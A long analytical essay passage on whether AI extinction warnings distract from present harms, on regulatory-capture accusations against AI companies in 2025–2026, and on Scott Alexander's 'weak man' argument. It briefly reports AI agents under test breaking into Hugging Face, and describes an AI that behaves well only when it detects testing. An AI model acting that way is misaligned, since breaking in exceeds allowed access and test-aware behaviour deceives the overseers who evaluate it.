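The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect. Six of the seven estimates are rises, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The one fall, in the second study, has an adjusted P-value just above 0.05. The third study was larger and found a slight rise, but it had no British participants, so it did not repeat the second exactly. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so the headlines may distract slightly from present harms, but a large distraction is unlikely.

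The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results support. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and expected the two to have about the same impact.

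A short experiment like this cannot show the effect of years of such headlines, and even the control group had lived through the publicity of 2023. Participants could also rate both bias and extinction highly, whereas an editor with limited space has to choose between stories. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and invited people to sign a petition, which come closer to a real choice, but they judged the distraction claim by the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction only in individuals. It leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

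A later survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose. It tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

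This suggests that warnings about extinction compete poorly for the public's attention. But present harms did not always rank above catastrophes. Weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality and mental health, although one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so better wording might have changed the order. The ranking is also relative, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages would move people to act, or none would.

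Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations concerned with public communication and the future of AI. They say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they were looking for a way to mobilise others. Their finding is more credible because it goes against the message that persuaded them, but it also supports the kind of campaign they want to run. They hope that anger over jobs and chatbots will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. A coalition built that way would contain the mixed motives described earlier and would need to be open about them.

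### Money for each kind of work

As evidence that resources have shifted, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 LessWrong post's figure of $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They do not compare this sum with spending on present harms, or show that the money would otherwise have gone to addressing those harms. A donor frightened of extinction might have given it to research on pandemics instead.

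*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) rejects the distraction argument, based partly on an analysis Erich Grunewald made in late 2023. Neither source is neutral, since Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development, and Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety side. Grunewald looked for signs that present harms had received less attention since the spring of 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI suddenly became news.

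He found few in the grants he could trace. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $110,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute also rose, from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have had little to do with the news that spring.

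Grunewald also compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for other AI topics. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Well-known critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during and after the publicity than before it.

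These figures make a collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that interest would have grown faster without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had increased interest in everything about AI, and Grunewald's statistical model could separate its effect from that of the extinction talk only by assuming that nothing else affected both kinds of search. He called the evidence weak, and it ends in 2023. He also came to think that people should argue about the size of the risks rather than about distraction, because anyone who agreed on the size would have little left to dispute.

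### How separate the researchers are

If AI safety and AI ethics are competing for researchers, neither was far ahead at the main conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keyword lists and then a language model to select the relevant ones. They counted 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. The count excludes research that companies and institutes publish on their own sites, where much safety work appears.

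They also found that among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but they also classified 51% of the repeat authors as mixed, though a single keyword from the other field was enough for that label. They warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of that dependence therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors, and has little to do with safety or ethics. The study shows that the two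 groups mostly work apart, but it does not test whether one takes anything from the other.

Researchers can also study the same problem without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Researchers in both fields worry about systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. But ethics researchers ask whether a person whom a system has turned down gets an explanation they can use, while safety researchers try to read a model's internal workings so that they can monitor and control it. Some topics belong almost entirely to one field, such as the management of workers by algorithm in ethics and AI that improves itself in safety.

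The language of safety papers and ethics papers has grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. If fear of extinction were pulling ethics researchers away from their subjects, one would expect ethics papers to move towards safety papers instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may explain part of the recent convergence by making everyone's prose more uniform.

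Alexander had argued for cooperation on similar grounds in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. He described an AI that learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test and returned to its faults afterwards. That would be a serious problem in software that makes parole decisions, and a worse one in a far more capable system that controls weapons. But he did not think people could work only on today's problems and leave later ones until they arrived.

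Experts' worries do not divide neatly into two sets either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most common choices were far from a consensus. These totals could still hide two camps with different priorities.

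The reply that the camps are less divided than they sound is therefore more convincing about the problems they work on than about the people themselves. Even a shared conference may not mean much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe meetings at which each side presents its priorities and avoids the hard questions, and Asilomar may have been partly like that. Most of Alexander's climate scientists accept both the present damage and the future danger, but many people in AI ethics do not believe in the future danger at all, so they have more reason to resent the attention it gets.

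### What lawmakers do with their time

Whether warnings about catastrophe have blocked or weakened laws on present harms is the part of the claim that matters most in practice, and it has been studied least. Loi and colleagues mention a policy fellow whom an Open Philanthropy programme placed with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later helped to lead the Senate's forums on AI. The placement is evidence of access, but the paper names no law on present harms that failed or became weaker because of it.

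Swoboda and colleagues answer with examples of their own. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. These cases show that leaders who had heard the warnings still acted on present harms. The veto supports their argument less than it seems to, because legislators had already spent time passing the bill, and a critic would say they should have spent that time on present harms.

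The UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments could handle present harms better. That division of labour is sensible unless those other bodies fail to do the work, which would make the summit's focus a distraction.

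Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once argued that warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms, has since said he was wrong, both about individual opinion and about the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to work together. His view carries some weight because he used to hold the opposite one, but it is still one observer's reading of events.

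A proper test would count bills and hearings on each kind of harm before and after spring 2023, and compare legislatures that heard a lot about extinction with those that heard little. Neither Loi and colleagues nor Swoboda and colleagues provide such a count, and the examples from 2023 and 2024 do not show how lawmakers have divided their time since then.

The count would also have to allow for laws that serve both purposes. Trippenbach and colleagues list safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection as measures that a scandal over chatbots might produce and that could also guard against catastrophe. Other measures require a choice between the two purposes. Swoboda and colleagues admit that cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that public anger could lead only to something as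 narrow as an age limit for chatbots. If lawmakers then considered AI dealt with, safety advocates would complain that present harms had distracted from catastrophic risks.

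## Who gains money and influence from warnings about AI

A warning about AI can bring its author money as well as attention, as Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". Short timelines are forecasts that AI will soon match people at most kinds of thinking. Taylor saw little merit in the technical arguments for them and thought incentives explained much of their popularity.

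Donors and governments pay more for a project that promises human-level AI in ten years than for one that promises it in a hundred, so project leaders have a reason to shorten their forecasts. The founder of the Human Brain Project, for instance, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was about ten years away, and later won a very large grant from the European Union. Taylor thought fear of foreign rivals added to this pressure. Secrecy also protects forecasts from criticism, because an organisation can say that publishing its reasons would help somebody build dangerous AI sooner, and outsiders can't find mistakes in reasons they never see. Critics also face social penalties. To study attitudes in the field, Taylor went through the Twitter replies to Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI).

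Scott Alexander objected in the comments, as he had to O'Neil two years earlier, that Taylor switched between two meanings of "scam": deliberate fraud and honest reasoning with an unconscious bias. He expected that she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased like everybody else. Taylor answered that she did not know how conscious Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous pyramid scheme, was of lying, and that such schemes work the same way regardless. The comparison is limited because a biased forecast can still come true, while Madoff's clients would have lost their money whatever he believed.

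Alexander also thought that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, or towards either American party. If a critic could find examples of bias whichever way the field leans, those examples are not evidence of which way it leans. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor replied that she could not have written the opposite essay without lying. She added that courts let people argue their side because some cases turn out to be stronger than others.

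Other readers, though, offered support for the opposite essay. One listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and other eminent researchers who had said that human-level AI was far off, and explained that many in the field feared for their credibility and funding if the hype collapsed. Another reader, whose view was closer to Taylor's, responded to Alexander's point that most of the people he knew who pushed short timelines worked in nonprofits. This reader said that think tanks and universities gain from announcing that a technology has great promise and great risks, because people then come to them for advice.

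Taylor's point about secrecy has held up better. One reader defended secrecy by citing nuclear weapons, arguing that even saying publicly that a bomb was possible would have done harm. But as another reader suggested, forecasters can publish their probabilities and say what share of their reasons they are withholding, so that the public at least knows how much it is taking on trust.

Six years later, a commenter returned to the thread and admitted to having been much too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. The commenter said the boosters had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI, "whatever their incentives", although some had argued badly. Taylor may well have described those incentives correctly, but they were a poor guide to how important AI would become.

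### How rules can pay the companies they govern

Taylor was writing mostly about grants and donations. By 2026 the more common accusation was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under.

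The accusation against large AI companies is that they gain from regulation prompted by their own warnings. Suppose a large company warns that its technology could cause a catastrophe, and lawmakers respond by requiring audits and risk reports that cost every AI company $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million spends half. Some startups close and others never open, so the large company keeps customers it would have lost to them. It gains overall if those customers bring in more than $20 million a year in profit.

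Who benefits from the rule depends largely on whom it exempts. If it applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the startup pays nothing and the large company is worse off. So a company's general support for regulation is weak evidence of capture, because a company honestly frightened of its own product would also want regulation. If the capture charge is right, companies that warn about AI will specifically lobby for rules that burden newcomers and resist rules that bind only themselves.

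A rule can also help a leading company by slowing everyone down. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026. But according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, a slowdown might save Anthropic billions of dollars in training costs and still give rivals a chance to catch up.

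### Company positions on state laws

California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted almost every newcomer. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement the year before. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI fits half of the prediction, since it had warned of catastrophe and then resisted a rule that would have bound mainly companies like itself. Anthropic fits less well, though the amendments it wanted also made the bill easier for Anthropic to comply with.

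California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires developers of the largest models to be open about their safety practices and protects whistleblowers. Its strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with it". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued for simple rules with thresholds that protect startups.

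David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded in October 2025 by accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. SB 53 is weak evidence for this, because a young company with little revenue is exempt from most of it. New York's RAISE Act isn't much better evidence. Clark worried in June 2025 that its fines could hurt smaller companies, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of burdening them. When the governor signed it that December, both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support while asking for a federal law.

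The dispute over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is harder to interpret. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that Amodei opposed a 2025 attempt to bar states from regulating AI, calling it "too blunt". A critic could call this capture, because small companies have more trouble than large ones complying with many different state laws. But if Amodei had supported the ban, a critic could have said that he wanted to escape regulation altogether. Neither choice would be evidence for a theory of his motives that explains both equally well. Alexander made much the same complaint about Taylor's examples.

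### The call to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarised his proposal. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek an understanding with China while keeping its limits on technology exports. According to The New Indian Express, he also wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could agree on limits.

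VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A critic could see this unusual agreement as the start of a cartel, since competitors usually profit from jointly limiting what they produce, but competitors who all feared the same thing would also agree.

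Sacks replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He wrote that if Amodei and Altman wanted to slow down, they should "go ahead". He argued that they had a duopoly at the frontier, so they didn't need permission, an antitrust exemption or a new regulator. If they refused to slow down without these, he wrote, it would show that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He also said they had selfish reasons for caution, because a serious cyberattack could expose them to enormous damages and customers prefer predictable products. Both motives are plausible, and neither involves shutting out newcomers.

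His challenge was reasonable but harder to meet than he suggested. A company that slows down alone is the only one to lose ground, since its rivals can keep going. Two companies that slow down together can still be overtaken by those behind them, and they may also face an antitrust suit.

Anthropic slowed down a little. It moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help improve later ones. Amodei wanted the law to set a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap is consistent with a company that fears losing ground if it waits alone, and also with one that asks more of others than of itself. According to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*,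 both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing their most advanced models and said they meant to slow development, not stop it.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and the waiting period, and that it create a power to block models whose abilities exceeded what their safeguards could handle. On the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He said it imposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small, customised models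 that businesses use.

Anthropic had partly done what Sacks asked for in September, and he still made the same accusation. His position could still be consistent, because a company can sincerely slow down and also ask for a law that would hurt its competitors. Whether the law would hurt them depends on its text, part of which existed by then.

### The bill that Anthropic drafted

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. To block a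 model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The best evidence for Sacks's charge is this draft's threshold for a "frontier" model, which is more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) used in training. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Leading models now take around 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If such a model costs $1 billion to train, one at the threshold would cost about $10 million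 at the same price per operation, which a well-funded startup can afford. The California and New York laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOPs.

Amodei denied in November that he wanted to hamper small companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as writing that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". That is hard to reconcile with a threshold so far below the frontier. The low threshold may have a safety reason, since people can download many smaller models and remove their safeguards. VandeHei and Allen say safety advocates have long raised this danger. But someone who wanted to burden competitors would also choose a low threshold, and Anthropic could have answered Sacks much better by raising it.

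Safety advocates, by contrast, attacked the same bill as too weak, comparing it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complained that evaluators under Anthropic's bill could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that a judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from allowing it. Both bills would override the main state laws on frontier AI, but only Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

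Bullock's overall verdict was milder. CNA quotes him calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying that it was more than other leading companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Sacks thought the bill too broad and Hashim thought it too weak, and both blamed Anthropic's business interests. They could both be right, because weak rules with a low threshold would cost a large company little and still be a nuisance to a small one. But Hashim explained the bill's weakness by a different motive from the one Sacks alleged. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. After that, a company would naturally want a judge between itself and the government, whether or not it also wanted to hold back startups.

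*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defending the draft. Cimino said that the damage thresholds came straight from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of a power to halt models. He promised clearer wording on pre-emption and said the company was still working out whether the ideas in Amodei's September essay could become legislation, which partly explains why the draft was so much weaker than the essay. Mowshowitz was unimpressed and thought it a bad sign that Anthropic had offered lawmakers such a weak starting point.

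Amodei's November essay went further than the draft. He now wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to be stricter in most areas, and he said that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) quotes the relevant passages. This position contradicts Sacks's claim in September that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability. Public pressure probably contributed to the change, and the midterms may have too. Democrats had won both houses of Congress (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and most of them have resisted weakening state laws. An essay commits Anthropic to less than a bill does, so the next text it sends to Congress will be better evidence of what it wants.

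### People who gain by denying the danger

The same reasoning applies to people who would have to pay for regulation. They gain if lawmakers think the danger is exaggerated, so they have reason to play it down and lobby against the rules, and many do. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in startups like the ones he defends. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but that Anthropic hyped them far beyond the evidence. Whether he is right about that doesn't depend on what he invests in.

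Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, has said that officials in the Biden administration told him not to fund AI startups, because two or three big companies would work closely with the government. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats his account. If accurate, the account is important evidence for the capture charge, but it comes from someone whose business such a policy would have hurt.

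President Trump has also dismissed AI fears as a "hoax". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge, since rules that would bankrupt the big companies would hardly help them crush their competitors. Trump has his own political reasons to play down the danger. His administration has relied on voluntary pledges and executive orders meant to sustain an AI boom that technology leaders say is driving the economy.

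Supporters and opponents of strict AI rules both spent money on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light federal rules to replace varied state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Brockman were among its main backers, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. These opening sums suggest that opponents of strict rules had more to spend, though supporters had wealthy backers too.

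Brockman has put his name to both positions. Fifteen months after the committee's launch, he and Altman were calling for limits on superintelligence. He may want national limits and object only to state ones, or the events of 2026 may have changed his mind. Either would be an ordinary explanation, but a critic looking for regulatory capture could easily conclude that he wants rules only when he can help write them.

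Sacks told CBS in September that politicians have an incentive to amplify fears about AI during an election season. He is probably right, since the data centre votes described earlier suggest that candidates could gain from hostility to the industry. But the companies that issue warnings don't always gain influence from them. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI's leaders and saw them as a political liability. According to VandeHei and Allen, eleven weeks passed after Amodei's first essay without a new law.

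### Gaining from a warning and giving it for the gain

Anthropic very probably benefits from its reputation for worrying about safety. Amodei says that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Its shares rose 5% on the day of his November essay, but they had been volatile since the company went public earlier that month, and one day's trading is weak evidence. None of this shows that he warns in order to benefit.

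One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the warnings came before the benefits. Amodei has worked on AI's risks since at least 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so he can't have started worrying about them to win favourable rules for the company. He could still be choosing which dangers to stress, or which remedies to propose, to suit the company. The low threshold in the draft bill is better evidence about that than his biography is.

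Some people warn about AI even when doing so goes against their own interests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that the race to build AI could threaten humanity by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models, which would be unlikely to help their employers. Anthropic's troubles with the government are weaker evidence of this, because neither the Pentagon ban nor the June suspension was clearly a punishment for its warnings.

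In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Reed Albergotti, a technology editor who has spent years judging corporate claims, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere but still condemns the company. Shapira argues that Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build advanced AI by building it while calling the safety problem manageable. This criticism is more serious than the capture charge, and it does not depend on anyone lying.

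The company's interests may have more effect on how far its warnings go. Amodei says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and he believes AI can be built safely. These may be good reasons, but they also allow Anthropic to stay in business. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* cites experts who say Amodei's plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain how the company would reach that conclusion.

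## The "superweapon" argument: how separate criticisms can discredit a whole group

Someone who decides that Anthropic's warnings suit its business too well may start to distrust everyone else who gives similar warnings, including people who have never earned anything from AI. Scott Alexander described this kind of spillover in his May 2014 Slate Star Codex post *Weak Men Are Superweapons*. Unlike a straw man, which is a terrible argument that nobody holds, a weak man is a bad argument or person that really exists but is unrepresentative, and that somebody brings up to discredit a whole side. Alexander's example was an atheist who attacks religion by describing the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation that pickets funerals.

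Alexander began with a quarrel on Tumblr between two people he called Alice and Beth. Alice said she hated people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism and know nothing about it. Beth had diagnosed herself after careful research, so the remark did not apply to her, but she objected anyway. Instead of saying she had meant other people, Alice insulted her. Alexander thought both of them expected people who diagnose themselves to be judged as a group, so that if Alice made the careless ones contemptible, people would despise Beth too, however careful she had been.

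### From true statements to a trapped person

Alexander argues that a weak man changes people's idea of the typical member of a group. A sparrow seems a more typical bird than an ostrich, but on a planet with only ostriches, emus and cassowaries, the first sparrow would look strange. When most Americans think of religion, they probably picture a bland local church. If they hear enough about Westboro, they may come to picture its founder, Fred Phelps, instead. A religious speaker then has to spend the first five minutes of a speech explaining that they don't picket funerals, and is unlikely to make a rousing case for religion after that.

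A criticism can discredit a whole group without being false or even general. The sentence "I hate black thugs who rob people" literally concerns only robbers, but Alexander doubted that this would reassure a black man who robs nobody. General statements are vaguer. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although most mosquitoes don't, and "men silence women" can sound true in the same way, but it leaves unclear how many men do it. Alexander thought even a statement about "some men" would make many men uneasy.

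In the second step, people who have watched a bad argument lose become resistant to better arguments for the same conclusion. A few weeks earlier, in Slate Star Codex's *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), Alexander had compared this to using cowpox to protect people from smallpox. A Christian hears that Jesus is a copy of the god Mithras, looks it up, finds it is untrue, and is more sceptical of the next argument from an atheist. In the later essay, the person who becomes resistant is an onlooker, who may feel that religion has been refuted after seeing atheists defeat creationism over and over.

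Alexander cited no experiments for either version, and the inoculation research he borrowed from supports the Christian's case better than the onlooker's. *Inoculation and/as doubt* (Compton, 2018) describes inoculation as requiring a threat, which makes people feel that one of their beliefs is vulnerable, and a refutation, which gives them the means to defend it. The Christian has both, but an onlooker with no strong view about religion has no belief under threat, so the essay applies the theory to a case that lacks one of its conditions.

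The onlooker might also lose interest in religion because of how he thinks the example was chosen. *Biased information as anti-information* argues that when people filter the arguments they present, a poor argument against a belief can rationally strengthen that belief. If critics lead with their best argument and it is poor, the ones they kept back are probably worse. By the same reasoning, an onlooker who thinks creationism is the best religion has to offer should expect little from the rest. But an atheist looking for the worst argument for religion will find a bad one however good the best one is. A weak man should therefore work mainly on listeners who don't know, or forget, that an opponent chose the example.

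In the last step of the argument, these effects accumulate until an individual cannot escape them. Alexander illustrated this with a Jew in czarist Russia who hears a true report that a Jewish man has killed a Christian child. The next day a priest preaches that the Jews killed Christ. Then people complain about greedy Jewish bankers, and then about Israeli atrocities (for which Alexander moves the story to the reign of an imaginary future czar). Nobody says that all Jews are evil, and objecting to any single remark would seem pedantic. Then a neighbour who owes the man money tells him to give up and apologise, because everybody will side with a Christian against a Jew. He has been trapped by "individually harmless but collectively dangerous statements" that were not about him.

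The vivid example makes the argument look stronger than it is. In czarist Russia, the law restricted where Jews could live, and mobs attacked them. A neighbour could make that threat because of these laws and attacks, not just because of a series of unfair conversations. Elsewhere, the damage done by similar talk depends on what the people who hear it can do to the group.

Before the 2014 essay, Alexander had set out the superweapon idea on a previous blog to address what he called "some of my worries about feminism". Calorion, a LessWrong reader, later noticed that all the entries had disappeared from Alexander's LiveJournal. The argument is now easiest to find in the essay, which repeats those worries alongside its other examples.

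### Counting only the labelled cases

In a hypothetical case, groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and ten people in each group commit an offence. A newspaper reports all twenty offences but names the offender's group only when it is A. A reader who counts the labelled reports gets 10 for A and 0 for B, although 1% of each group offended. A reader who knows the newspaper's habit can work out that the other ten offenders belong to B. A third reader, who already suspects A, may assume that the unlabelled offenders also belong to A and conclude that A's rate is 2%.

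If the newspaper labelled every offender, all three readers would count ten on each side. That would correct their comparison of the groups, but not fully correct their picture of a typical member. A reader who knows nobody in A would have read about ten of its members, all offenders, and none of the other 990.

Something similar happened in eastern Germany. The German press code discouraged journalists from mentioning a suspect's minority background unless it helped readers understand the crime. After hundreds of sexual assaults in Cologne and other cities on New Year's Eve 2015, most newspapers at first left out the suspects' origins, and many people accused them of a cover-up. In July 2016 the Sächsische Zeitung, a Dresden daily, announced that it would always give offenders' origins, including when they were German.

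In *The Usual Suspects*, Keita, Renault and Valette (2022) used the change as a natural experiment. They collected 402,819 articles about crime from 25 German newspapers between 2014 and 2018. After the announcement, the Sächsische Zeitung's rate of disclosing offenders' origins rose by about eight percentage points compared with the other newspapers, mainly because it identified more offenders as German. The amount of crime it covered and the tone of its articles did not change relative to the others. They then used a national survey that follows the same people over time to compare how German citizens' concern about immigration changed in areas where the newspaper sold well and areas where it did not.

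Concern fell where the newspaper sold well. The effect was small. Keita and colleagues estimate that the policy persuaded about 2.6% of the people it could have persuaded. Young people and those with few qualifications changed their views most. Respondents also became more likely to worry about crime as a separate problem, which suggests that they connected it less closely with immigrants. The software that searched the articles for origins made many mistakes, but these do not affect the main comparison, which relies on sales and survey answers.

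The study supports the idea that one-sided labelling misleads readers, but it doesn't establish how. Readers may have been counting labelled cases, or assuming that an offender whose nationality wasn't given was foreign. The paper also discusses another possible explanation, an economic model of stereotypes in which people exaggerate whatever most distinguishes one group from another, even if it is true of only a few members. In that model, hearing about more German criminals makes crime seem less distinctive of foreigners.

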